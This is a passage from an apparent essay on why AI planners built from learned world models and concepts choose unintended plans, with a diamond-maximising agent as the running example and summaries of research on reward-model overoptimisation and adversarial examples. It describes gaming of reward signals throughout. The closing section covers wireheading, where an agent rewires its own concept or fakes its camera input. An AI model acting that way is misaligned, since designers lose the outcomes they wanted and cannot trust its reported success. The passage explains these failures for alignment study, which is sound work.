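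At a temperature of 0.10, the learned monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so it didn't need a trick. Higher temperatures made the learned game harder and less predictable, so a strategy that relied on one flaw no longer worked reliably. The best agent came from a learned game that was harder than the real one, but at 1.30 the learned game was too hard to learn much from.

### Closing the train-test gap

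Current planners usually work with images. A network pretrained on pictures turns each camera image into a list of features, called a *latent state*, and the world model predicts how that state will change. The designers supply a picture of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is close to the picture's latent state. This closeness serves as the concept's response. A plan can fail for the same reasons, and researchers can check every forecast in a simulator.

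In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues started from the mismatch described above, where engineers train a world model to predict the next state but then use it to choose actions. On the PushT task, where a pusher moves a T-shaped block into position, their original model made larger errors on planned actions than on recorded ones. They tried two ways of training the model further.

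*Online world modeling* collects data from the states the planner visits. A simulator executes the planner's plan, and the model trains on what actually happened. *Adversarial world modeling* uses recorded steps instead of a simulator. It shifts a step's state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state despite the shift.

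The table shows success rates in percent on PushT and two navigation tasks. The gradient planner uses Adam, a standard refinement of gradient descent. The sampling planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, which tries many plans, keeps the best few, and samples new ones around them. With replanning, the agent observes where it is and makes a new plan from there.

| Task | World model | Gradient planner, one plan | Gradient planner, replanning | Sampling planner, replanning |
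|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Original | 54 | 76 | 92 |
| PushT | Online | 52 | 76 | 92 |
| PushT | Adversarial | 82 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | Original | 24 | 68 | 90 |
| PointMaze | Online | 14 | 88 | 96 |
| PointMaze | Adversarial | 70 | 94 | 98 |
| Wall | Original | 10 | 80 | 82 |
| Wall | Online | 18 | 80 | 90 |
| Wall | Adversarial | 34 | 94 | 94 |

With adversarial training, the gradient planner matched or beat the original model's sampling planner in about a tenth of the time. The online method helped the gradient planner much less, which is surprising because its extra data came from the states that planner visits. The online method used fewer training runs on two of the three tasks, which may partly explain the difference.

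Adversarial training may also help by making the score change more smoothly as the actions change, which makes good plans easier to find by small steps. Some of the gain may therefore come from better search rather than more accurate predictions. But in PushT, both methods did reduce the model's errors on planned actions, to below its errors on recorded actions.

The gains were smaller on harder problems. When Parthasarathy and colleagues moved the PushT goal from 25 steps away to 50, the gradient planner succeeded 16% of the time with the original model and 26% with the adversarially trained one. In a task where a robot arm pushes loose particles into a shape, adversarial training made the sampling planner's results slightly worse.

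### Is the forecast really to blame?

A low success rate does not prove that the world model is at fault, because the planner may never have tried a good plan. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes with the test for prediction error described earlier, executing plans in a simulator and applying the planner's own score to the real results.

On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the world model's predictions were unreliable, though the score itself was sound. When a successful plan was compared with a failed one, the score was higher for the successful plan 94% of the time using the real outcomes, but only 54% of the time using the predicted outcomes, which is close to chance. In one case, the model predicted that the arm would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

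Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger. On Metaworld, the predicted results improved in 108 of 112 tasks. Real successes fell from 45 to 43 with one world model and rose from 27 to 34 with another, though the increase could easily be due to chance. On PushT, where the planner had mostly failed to find good plans, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96 with the first model.

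In the most convincing part of the study, Jia and colleagues changed only the world model, rounding the weights of a PushT model to fewer and fewer bits. At full precision, the model wrongly ranked an attempted plan above a known solution in 22% of the failures. This rose to 80% at six bits and 100% at three bits.

Other recent work suggests that people blame world models too readily:

- Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, changed only how the planner samples actions, and failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. They conclude that the search caused at least 55% of the original failures. But their definition of a search failure includes picking an overrated plan when a better search would have avoided it, so some of these failures also involve wrong forecasts.
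- *IMWM* (2026) gave a planner perfect predictions of the dynamics and found that it barely improved, because a limited search still missed the good plans.
- Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, looked at planners that forecast far ahead but carry out only the first part of a plan before replanning. Scoring the end of the full forecast judges a moment the agent never reaches by that plan. Scoring the end of the executed part instead repaired two of the tasks with the same kind of model.

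Vesessook and Yang also tested a navigation task where heading straight for the goal is a mistake. Planning with the best single score of the predicted state succeeded 26.5% of the time. Giving the planner waypoints and a separate controller for moving between them raised the success rate to between 78.8% and 92.7%, so the learned representation was already usable.

A high success rate can also hide poor plan selection. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a maze planner that succeeded in 91% of episodes, even though its top-scoring plan at the end of a search was no more likely to work than a random candidate from that search. Replanning and a wide search made up for the poor selection.

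### Penalizing plans the models disagree about

If the planner knew where its forecasts were unreliable, it could avoid those plans. A common method is to train several world models on the same data from different random starting points. They should agree where the data pinned down the answer and differ where it did not. The planner subtracts a penalty for the disagreement:

score(p) = Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − λuₜ), with uₜ = (1/d) Σⱼ Varₘ[ fₘ⁽ʲ⁾(sₜ, aₜ) ].

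Here rₜ is the predicted reward at step t (or, for these planners, the concept's response), and γ discounts later steps. The function fₘ is the m-th model's prediction from state sₜ and action aₜ. The score takes the variance across the models for each of the d predicted quantities j, then averages these variances. The designers choose λ, the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, gives code for this score with an added term for safety costs.

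The agent that is thinking of pressing graphite has four world models. For the press, they predict 100, 100, 60 and 20 diamonds, an average of 70 with a variance of 1,100. For the jeweller's stock, they predict 39, 40, 40 and 41, an average of 40 with a variance of 0.5. Without a penalty, the agent buys the press. With λ = 0.05, the press scores 70 − 55 = 15 and the jeweller's stock still scores almost 40, so the agent buys the stock.

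*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes two well-known methods that use disagreement differently. MOPO subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, as above, while MOReL ends the forecast in a heavily penalized state once the plan reaches situations the models can't predict reliably.

The penalty fails if the models share a mistake. Four models that learned the same wrong chemistry would all predict 100 diamonds, and the penalty would be zero. Khan and Šiljak found something similar in three world models for PushT. For predictions one step ahead, disagreement was a fair guide to the real error, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Over forecasts of up to 50 steps, which is how a planner uses the models, its reliability fell to near chance. When Khan and Šiljak made the floor slippery, the physical error rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but disagreement dropped by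 about a quarter. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the physics, increased disagreement more than any change in friction did.

They traced this to the models not using the block's responses to earlier pushes, so none of the predictions accounted for the change in the floor. More models of the same kind would not have helped. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports a related problem in recurrent world models, whose long forecasts tend to drift toward familiar states. The models' predictions agree there, even though the real world has reached a different state.

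A penalty also counts against good but unfamiliar plans. In *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026), some penalty weights improved results on three tasks, but every weight tried lowered success on a fourth. An alternative is to keep the plan close to recorded behaviour. Jia and colleagues solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks by averaging the 30 most relevant recorded action sequences and executing the result, without using the world model. When they used the model to choose among the same 30 sequences, they solved at most 87. Averaging requires many demonstrations and the intended final position of the robot's hand.

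### Replanning after a few steps

Replanning limits how far errors can build up. The agent carries out part of the plan, observes the result, and plans again from its actual state. This clears the accumulated error but doesn't undo any damage it has already done. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' Wall task, replanning alone raised the gradient planner's success rate with the original model from 10% to 80%.

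Replanning works best when mistakes are easy to undo. On two navigation tasks, Yin and colleagues counted 179 failures in 600 episodes after the standard planner's first plan and 33 after its third. On PushT, with one of the same models, failures fell only from 23 to 19 in 150 episodes. A badly pushed block may be harder to correct than a step in the wrong direction, which an agent can reverse by turning round.

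### What a perfect forecast would change

Suppose the designers replace the diamond agent's world model with an oracle. Then M(p) = T(p) for every plan, so the prediction error is always zero. The graphite press drops to 0 points, but the liemond factory keeps its 200 because its forecast was already right. The agent therefore builds the factory.

The agent may even end up with more liemonds than before, because the oracle would let it find the recipe with the highest yield. With a poor understanding of chemistry, it could have ruined the first batch.

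*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* generalizes this point. As δ goes to zero, the safe horizon goes to infinity, so a perfect world model is never exploitable. Even then, a wrong reward can reverse the ranking of policies. In the paper's example, one reward function rewards pressing the first button and the other rewards pressing the second. Neither depends on what happens afterwards, so no error in the world model could affect the ranking, but the best action still differs between them.

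The other remedies don't prevent liemonds either, for the same reason. Several accurate models would all predict liemonds, so there would be no disagreement to penalize. An agent that replanned after the first batch would see that the batch matched its prediction and continue with the plan.

### When the agent would fix the error itself

A planner that scores plans with its present concept already has a reason to improve its forecasts. When the press produces graphite, the agent has fewer diamonds by its own standard as well as the designers'. It can also detect the problem without help by comparing its predictions with what it observes. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, disagreement between models fell, but the error observed one step later roughly doubled.

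The agent may even pay to check its world model's prediction before acting on it. Suppose it can afford either the press or the jeweller's forty diamonds, and its world model gives the press a 50% chance of making 100 diamonds and a 50% chance of making none. Buying the press would yield 50 diamonds on average. Testing the method on a little graphite first would cost as much as two diamonds. If the test works, the agent buys the press and ends up with 98 diamonds. If not, it goes to the jeweller and ends up with 38. The average with the test is 68, so the agent does better by testing first than by buying the press untested.

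The agent tests the press first only if its world model gives some chance that the press doesn't work. If the model gave the press a 100% chance of working, testing first would score 98 and buying at once would score 100, so the agent would skip the test even if the model was wrong.

Sometimes an agent gets no evidence that its world model predicted the wrong outcome. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, distinguishes failures that block the next action from failures that give no sign when they happen. Some silent failures, such as forgetting to salt a soup, can still be corrected, but others can't, and replanning won't help with those even if the agent discovers them.

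The diamond agent could have this problem too. Suppose it plans to improve the colour of the jeweller's forty diamonds by heating them in an open furnace, but its world model does not include the fact that diamonds burn in air at high temperatures. After the diamonds burn, the agent finds the furnace empty and corrects its world model. This keeps it from repeating the mistake, but it cannot recover the diamonds.

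*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where even a model trained on examples of an accident may fail to predict it. An agent can cross thin ice to its goal in 10 steps, but half the time it falls through and stays stuck until the episode ends at step 50. Crossing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, while a detour takes 20. A world model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of crossing and falling, which is a state between the two with no fall in it, so the planner crosses the ice.

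A larger search did little to fix this. When Chowdhury and colleagues let the planner try 20 to 22 times as many plans on four such tasks, success rose by ten percentage points on one and hardly changed on the others. Sampling eight possible futures for each plan and averaging the estimated time to the goal over them helped more, raising success from 70% with a single forecast to 91%. The method learned that falls are permanent from recorded episodes in which agents fell and never got out. If a kind of accident were missing from the records, the method would have nothing to learn from until one had happened.

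## When the concept misclassifies a correctly predicted outcome

In a classification error, the world model predicts the outcome correctly, but the agent's concept counts it as a success when the designers would not. The agent gets what it expected, so it has no sign that something went wrong, as it did when the furnace burned the diamonds. In the notation above, M(p) = T(p), so under current-concept evaluation the whole gap between the plan's score and its worth is C(T(p)) − D(T(p)).

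The agent may even be able to predict that its designers would object. An AI that has read widely about jewellery can probably predict that a jeweller would throw out a tray of fakes. But the planner ranks plans by one concept's response, and the jeweller's opinion changes the ranking only if it changes that response, so a better-informed AI can keep making the same error.

A concept can lead a planner to underrate outcomes as well as overrate them. The planner carries out plans it overrates but passes over plans it underrates, so underrating is harder to notice. Underrating can still do harm if the planner works to prevent an outcome the designers would have welcomed.

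### What would activate "diamond" the most?

Suppose an object's score under the concept is 0.5 × sparkle + 0.3 × hardness + 0.2 × clarity, on scales where an ordinary diamond has 1 of each. A diamond scores 1 and a piece of window glass perhaps 0.4. The concept works well as long as the planner compares ordinary objects. Then the planner considers a soft, cloudy film covered in microscopic prisms, with a sparkle of 6 and a hardness and clarity of 0. The film scores 3. No diamond can score that high, because its sparkle depends on how diamond bends light, which the planner can't change.

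Critics of such designs argue that this is the normal result. If a plan's score rises with the activation of the "diamond" concept, the winning plan is the one whose outcome activates the concept most, and there is no particular reason for that outcome to contain diamonds. They add that simpler goals don't seem to help. A planner that scores plans for petting dogs or planting flowers also needs something that recognizes success across an enormous range of outcomes. (Whether a real agent would go looking for such outcomes is a separate question, which comes up later.)

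Capping the response only partly helps. If no object can get more than 1 point, the film ties with the diamond. But the planner will then choose whichever it can make more of, and fakes are usually easier to make.

### Three causes

Sometimes the designers have picked the wrong concept. Designers who use Byrnes's method to find "human flourishing" from videos might instead pick out a person saying that phrase. A planner aimed at that concept could succeed by making recordings of it. Besides the interpretability checks described earlier, Byrnes wants the AI to treat the real world as real and videos as not real. He thinks this might require some training with a robot body, which could put the project behind its competitors.

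Some concepts are harder to find than others. To locate "I am being corrigible and helpful" without excellent interpretability, the designers would have to identify times when the AI was being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it is sincere. Byrnes also doubts that "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, would work. He associates it with philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, and has no idea what it would look like in practice. A planner using such a concept would have very little to compare outcomes against.

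The designers may instead find the right concept, but one that doesn't properly cover some unusual cases. For example, an AI devoted to "human flourishing" might stop people from using technology to change their bodies or minds, because "transhuman flourishing" matches the concept poorly, even if those people would be flourishing by any sensible standard. Byrnes expects many other problems like this.

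Third, features that always occurred together may stop doing so in new conditions. Until the 1950s, practically everything with the crystal structure of diamond had formed in nature. Then laboratories began to make diamonds, and having this structure no longer implied having formed in nature. A concept learned before then would still respond to a laboratory stone, but the response would depend on how much weight each feature happened to have. The associations that Byrnes calls "human flourishing" could stop occurring together in the same way.

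A few examples can usually distinguish these causes. If the concept fails on ordinary diamonds, it is the wrong concept. If it classifies those correctly but fails on a strange object that everybody would classify the same way, it has a gap. If people are also unsure how to classify the object, it probably has only some of the features that usually occur together in diamonds. D(x) and the classification error are then undefined until somebody decides what the goal was meant to include.

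### Images that fool a classifier

Classification error is easiest to study when there is nothing to forecast. An image classifier receives the image itself, so any mistake comes from the classifier.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on such mistakes, explains why they are easy to produce. To train a network, engineers calculate how a slight change in each of its parameters would change its error. An attacker can do the same calculation for the pixels to work out how to change the image. A change too faint for people to notice can make the network confidently give an absurd answer. Researchers call such images *adversarial examples*.

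Justin Gilmer and colleagues used a simple case to show why ordinary tests miss these flaws. They trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training points, it made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. Yet it had learned an ellipsoidal boundary, and most of the axes were too short or too long, so the boundary passed inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one.

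To see how both can be true, suppose the network assigns a point to the inner sphere when

α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + αₙxₙ² < 1.

On the inner sphere the xᵢ² add up to 1, and on the outer sphere they add up to 1.3² = 1.69, so an axis is right if its α lies between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.59 and 1. If there are 500 dimensions, and half the α's are 0.4 and half are 1.2, every axis is wrong. But a random point has its weight spread over all the axes, so the α's average out to about 0.8. The sum is then about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, which puts both points on the correct side of 1. The chance of a mistake on a random point is less than one in a trillion. But the point where the inner sphere meets an axis with an α of 1.2 gives a sum of 1.2, so the network misclassifies it. Random testing would practically never find that point, while following the gradient would lead straight to it.

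Andrew Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial examples differently. They think networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that do help identify what is in a photograph. As evidence, they trained a network only on altered images, such as birds made to pass for bicycles and labelled as bicycles. It then classified unaltered photographs well. If they are right, the attacker is separating features that go together in the data, as laboratories did with diamonds. This would also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others, which would be surprising if each network had its own random flaws.

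### Text written to please a reward model

A reward model scores a finished text, so this case involves no forecasting either. To measure the reward model's errors, researchers need a substitute for D. They usually use the method Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a large, fixed model stands in for human judgment and a smaller model learns to imitate the large one.

When answers are very short, researchers can test a reward model on every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. A token is a word or piece of text that the model treats as a unit, and each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

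In one of the smaller models, an exhaustive search found sensible top answers, including "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The lowest scores were less sensible, with "pathologist" at −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. The models also gave lower scores to references to some identity groups, possibly because of training meant to prevent harmful text. Their rankings differed a great deal, even between models from the same developer. A quarter of a million answers is still a tiny number compared with all possible paragraphs, let alone plans.

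In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit votes, then left it unchanged as their standard of story quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its choices between two whole stories, and then trained story-writing models on the smaller judges' verdicts about the models' own new stories. The large judge corresponds to D and each small judge to C.

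Some of the small judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. On a fixed set of human stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the large judge more often at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, the verdict-only judge trained the better writer, according to the large judge. The average gap between the writers' best results was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the better writer would win about two-thirds of comparisons. Resampling the comparisons put five of the eight gaps clearly above zero.

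Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the reasoning may not be the cause. But they saw a similar result with a single judge. It agreed with the large judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet training with the earlier version produced the better writer. Accuracy measures how often C and D disagree on ordinary stories, but a writer that optimizes against C is affected more by which stories they disagree on.

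Longer optimization sometimes undid the gains. With one reasoning judge, the large judge's rating of the writer rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had received no special training. Larger writers also peaked sooner. With the same reasoning judge, the largest writer peaked at around step 130, the next largest at around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the run. Stronger optimizers may find a judge's flaws faster, which would explain this pattern, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

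The large judge is also a learned concept and probably has gaps. In one setting, 94% of the winning writer's stories opened with the same line. When a different, larger model compared stories from two settings, it preferred those by the verdict-only judges' writers in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The study is therefore better evidence that small judges misclassify stories by the large judge's standard than that any writer improved for human readers.

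More labels reduce the errors, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a ceiling on how much real quality can improve when people have compared M pairs of answers:

improvement ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here σ is the spread of real quality, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question. K measures how far the selection departs from picking at random. For the best of N candidates, K is about log N − 1. If the search is long and p is 1, labelling 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, raises the ceiling by about 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Once K exceeds the other term, a longer search can't raise the ceiling.

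The derivation assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. That seems too pessimistic for a learned concept, which is useful because it generalizes. Even so, the formula fits the experiments well. Small reward models were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest reward model, growth with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best improvement, compared with 99.0% for growth with log M and only 57% for growth in proportion to M. The data therefore hardly distinguish the first two.

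Engineers use the same approach when they train a network on measured examples, such as proteins, and then search for the design it scores highest. The network receives the exact design as input, but if its score represents how the protein will behave in the laboratory, an inaccurate score may also be a prediction error. Text is therefore the cleaner test for classification error.

### Is the most face-like image a face?

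An argument about faces shows why people can look at the same networks and disagree about how serious this error is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human values are fragile. For example, an AI that valued experience but not variety might fill the universe with copies of one excellent moment. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces could be called fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet networks that generate faces don't leave out noses. If an AI learns human values as well as it learns faces, Grace suggested, the remaining difference may be small enough to be harmless.

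The alignment researcher Nate Soares was unimpressed. He wanted to see whether the image that a network rates as *most* face-like would look human.

Others thought that this missed how image generators work. A face generator turns random numbers into a typical face, and its most probable output is an ordinary one. It doesn't search for the image with the highest "face" score. Searching that way, by changing an image until a classifier responds as strongly as possible, tends to produce the swirling, inhuman pictures made famous by Google's DeepDream program, and people don't use that method to make pictures of faces.

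A planner, however, uses a concept by searching for whatever scores highest on it. Soares's defenders compared this to writing an excellent essay. The writer needs a standard of quality that still works on the essay that scores highest, rather than a way to find the most probable essay, which would be dull at best. The defenders seem to be right about this. Grace's generators show that a network can learn what faces are like without omitting a major part, but they don't show that a network's "face" score is reliable at its maximum, as a planner needs it to be.

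The other side then replied that modern image generators often get good results by combining a model of which images are typical with a score for how well an image matches a request, and that a planner could perhaps do the same with futures. The defenders answered that these generators draw faces well because faces are common in their training images. They predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces, then pushed toward faces by a classifier, would produce poor or nightmarish results. A very good future might differ from the present as much as faces differ from all other images.

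*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment that partly meets Soares's demand. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist small alterations, then searched for larger ones that would still change the classifiers' answers. They allowed a total change of up to 30, on a scale where two ordinary photographs differ by about 130. The altered images also changed people's answers, often to the same animal the classifiers chose, while random alterations of the same size had no effect.

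But the search had to stay fairly close to a real photograph, and people saw each image for at most 0.8 seconds. A planner's search has no such limits. The experiment also suggests that human judgment has weak points not far from ordinary images. One participant in the argument about faces had already guessed that an image that maximized the response of a person's own face-detecting circuits would probably look strange too.

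### What natural latents guarantee

If an AI and its designers provably had the same concept, classification error might seem impossible. Wentworth and Lorell prove something in this direction. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains its observations with a *latent*, an internal variable such as the bias of a die. The theorem needs three assumptions:

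- Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
- Each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects X₁ and X₂. Once the latent is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Alice can work out her latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets the last two conditions is a *natural latent*. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew Bob's could in principle calculate hers. This is because X₁ and X₂ each reveal Alice's latent, and Bob's latent must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share. No weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his own latent, and hers must be recoverable from either.

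For a diamond, X₁ and X₂ could be the two halves of a stone. Either half reveals the crystal structure, and once that is known, knowing the scratches on one half barely helps predict those on the other. "Has the structure of diamond" is therefore roughly a natural latent. An AI that predicts and explains the two halves as well as a jeweller does must contain that information somewhere, but it may be spread across the AI, and the designers would still have to find it.

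Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell show that knowing Bob's latent then leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's, where ε₁ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of the second condition and ε₂ how far Alice's falls short of the third. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The first batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the second. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

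This limit is an average over the outcomes that the agents expect. For a yes-or-no concept, 0.12 bits would allow disagreement in about 1.6% of cases. If the AI's "diamond" differs from the designers' in only one outcome in a million, the uncertainty is about 0.00002 bits. Even then, a search through millions of outcomes can find and choose one of the exceptions, as in the earlier example of a flaw that affects one plan in a million.

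Even the exact theorem holds only "with probability 1", which leaves out any outcome that neither agent thinks possible. A planner can also bring about situations nobody has seen before, where the two agents' predictions may no longer match. Protecting against search would require bounding the worst disagreement between the concepts, which is much harder than bounding the average.

### Labelling what a search finds

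The obvious remedy is to search for outcomes that fool the concept, have people label them, and train the concept on the labels. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the standard version for images. Training normally looks for parameters θ that make the average error small. *Adversarial training* looks for parameters that make the error small even after the worst alteration δ within a permitted size ε:

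minimize over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and L the network's error. As in the adversarial world modeling described earlier, the network trains on the altered input paired with the original answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that, on handwritten digits, an attacker had to make changes that people could understand to fool the resulting network, such as erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4. The network was still vulnerable to some other kinds of attack.

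In 2018 Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how far adversarial training could remove a network's flaws. Yudkowsky expected networks to keep odd flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, even with any realistic increase in computing power. Christiano thought that classifying every altered image correctly probably just takes more capacity and data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough of both, adversarial training would probably work. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cautiously favours Christiano because of the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues.

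One reader of the essay objected that the method doesn't carry over easily to plans. With images, engineers assume that a slightly altered bird is still a bird, so they can reuse the original label. But two futures can differ in one small detail that matters enormously, so someone has to judge each of them. Engineers also have to specify in advance which alterations an attacker is allowed to make, but a planner that can act on the whole world might do almost anything.

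A world model is easier to repair than a concept because its designers can carry out a plan and check the model's prediction against what happened. Watching a liemond factory at work won't tell them whether liemonds count as diamonds.

### Giving unfamiliar outcomes lower scores

When labels are scarce, the designers can make the concept pessimistic. They can subtract a penalty that grows as an outcome becomes less like the labelled examples. They can also run the search during training and train the concept to give lower scores to the high-scoring outcomes the search finds, unless labelled data support the high scores. Some theory supports pessimism. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* recounts, Zhu and colleagues (2023) showed that optimizing the plain best estimate of a reward can fail where optimizing a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant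 cases well enough.

It is hard to choose how pessimistic a planner should be. Raychev and colleagues varied a setting that keeps a writer close to its original behaviour, which is a related form of caution. The large judge's best rating was 357 with the strongest setting and 1,122 with the weakest. In that range, caution prevented far more improvement than damage. A longer run or a worse judge might have reversed the result, and a planner's designers wouldn't have a large judge to check against.

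Pessimism also doesn't help when the concept itself is wrong. If the labelled examples are videos of people saying "human flourishing", another such video is familiar, so pessimism wouldn't penalize it. Pessimism makes underrating worse, because a pessimistic concept of "human flourishing" would penalize transhumans twice, once for matching the concept poorly and once for being new.

### Several candidate concepts

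The designers could also find several concepts that might be the right one and combine their scores. Suppose an AI has learned three that resemble "diamond". One responds to the crystal structure, one to sparkling stones, and one to gems from a mine. The planner considers three outcomes:

| Outcome | Crystal structure | Sparkling stone | Gem from a mine | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
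| 40 mined diamonds | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 laboratory diamonds | 200 | 200 | 0 | 133 | 0 |
| 500 cubic zirconias | 0 | 500 | 0 | 167 | 0 |

With the average score, the planner makes cubic zirconias, a common imitation, because one badly mistaken concept's score outweighs the other two. With the lowest score, it buys the forty mined diamonds. That is safe, but if the designers are happy with laboratory stones, they end up with 160 fewer diamonds than they could have had. The middle score would get the laboratory diamonds here, but it would fail if two concepts shared a mistake.

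Concepts that come from similar training are likely to share mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), cited in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that ensembles of reward models reduce this kind of exploitation without eliminating it. The ten models that Christian and colleagues tested ranked answers very differently, which is useful for finding errors by checking them against one another. But they also shared biases, such as overrating frequent words, that combining their scores wouldn't remove. Candidate concepts taken from a single AI might have even more in common.

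### Asking people

The designers can at least use disagreement between the candidates to decide what to ask. In the table, all three concepts agree about the mined diamonds, so the designers needn't ask about those. A single question about laboratory stones would help more than thousands of labels for ordinary ones. If the designers say that laboratory stones count, they can drop the "gem from a mine" concept. The lowest score among the other two is then 200 for the laboratory diamonds, 40 for the mined ones and still 0 for the cubic zirconias, so the planner makes 200 real diamonds.

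The planner could ask such a question whenever its candidates disagree or an outcome is unlike anything people have labelled. A powerful planner might have to ask about nearly every plan worth considering, and people answer slowly. They also have to judge the outcome from a description or a picture. If the planner selects outcomes partly for how people will rate them, it may find ones that look good to people for bad reasons, as the altered photographs looked like other animals.

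People have no settled view on whether some outcomes fit a concept. If asked whether a society of transhumans is a case of human flourishing, some would say yes, others would say no, and many would say it depends on details they hadn't thought about. The designers could train the concept on the majority's view, but the planner would then be pursuing a first reaction to a question most of those people had never considered.

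## When the planner steers its own activations

Suppose the designers have finally corrected the concept, and it responds to diamonds and nothing else. The agent may still choose a worthless plan if it can make the concept respond more strongly by acting on itself. It could do this in three ways:

- **Rewiring the concept.** The agent carries out a plan that changes the concept, so that "diamond" later fires at gravel or at nothing at all.
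- **Faking the evidence.** The agent leaves the concept alone but feeds its senses false information, for example by taping a photograph of diamonds over its camera.
- **Planning with impossible states.** During the search, the planner adjusts the internal states that represent future outcomes until the concept responds strongly to them, although no plan would lead there.

Rewiring and faking are usually called *wireheading*. In both, the agent obtains a reward or satisfaction signal by tampering with the signal instead of achieving what it measures. The agent has to choose such a plan over others, and whether it does depends on what the planner's score measures. But impossible states can mislead the planner before the agent has done anything.

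### Two ways to score a plan

Under current-concept evaluation, the planner applies its present concept C to the outcome that its world model predicts:

S_now(p) = C(M(p)).

The planner could instead score a plan by the activation it predicts it will have afterwards:

S_later(p) = C′(O(M(p))).

Here C′ is the concept as the plan would leave it, and O(x) is what the agent's senses would report in outcome x. The two rules agree about most ordinary plans, but not about these:

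| Plan | Predicted outcome | Score by the present concept | Score by the later activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the jeweller's stock | 40 diamonds | 40 | 40 |
| Tape a photograph of 500 diamonds over the camera | No diamonds | 0 | 500 |
| Rewire the concept to fire at 1,000 | No diamonds | 0 | 1,000 |
| Spend the electricity money on a bigger collection | 60 diamonds, agent switched off | 60 | 0 |

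The agent buys the bigger collection if it evaluates plans with its current concept, but rewires itself if it goes by the later activation. Both versions make the same forecasts, and neither expects rewiring to produce any diamonds. The second version rewires itself because it is maximizing something other than diamonds, not because it is mistaken about what will happen.

When the planner scores plans by the later activation, S(p), the self-steering term, S(p) − C(M(p)), is 500 for the photograph, 1,000 for the rewiring and −60 for the bigger collection. The bigger collection has an S(p) of 0 because the agent won't be running to see it.

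Current-concept evaluation rejects the photograph only if the concept responds to predicted diamonds. Many of the image-based planners described earlier instead compare the predicted camera image with a picture of the goal. Such a planner would give the photograph 500 points even by its current concept, because the camera would show 500 diamonds. Under the formula, this is a classification error, and the designers would have to fix it by choosing a different concept.

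### The paper moon

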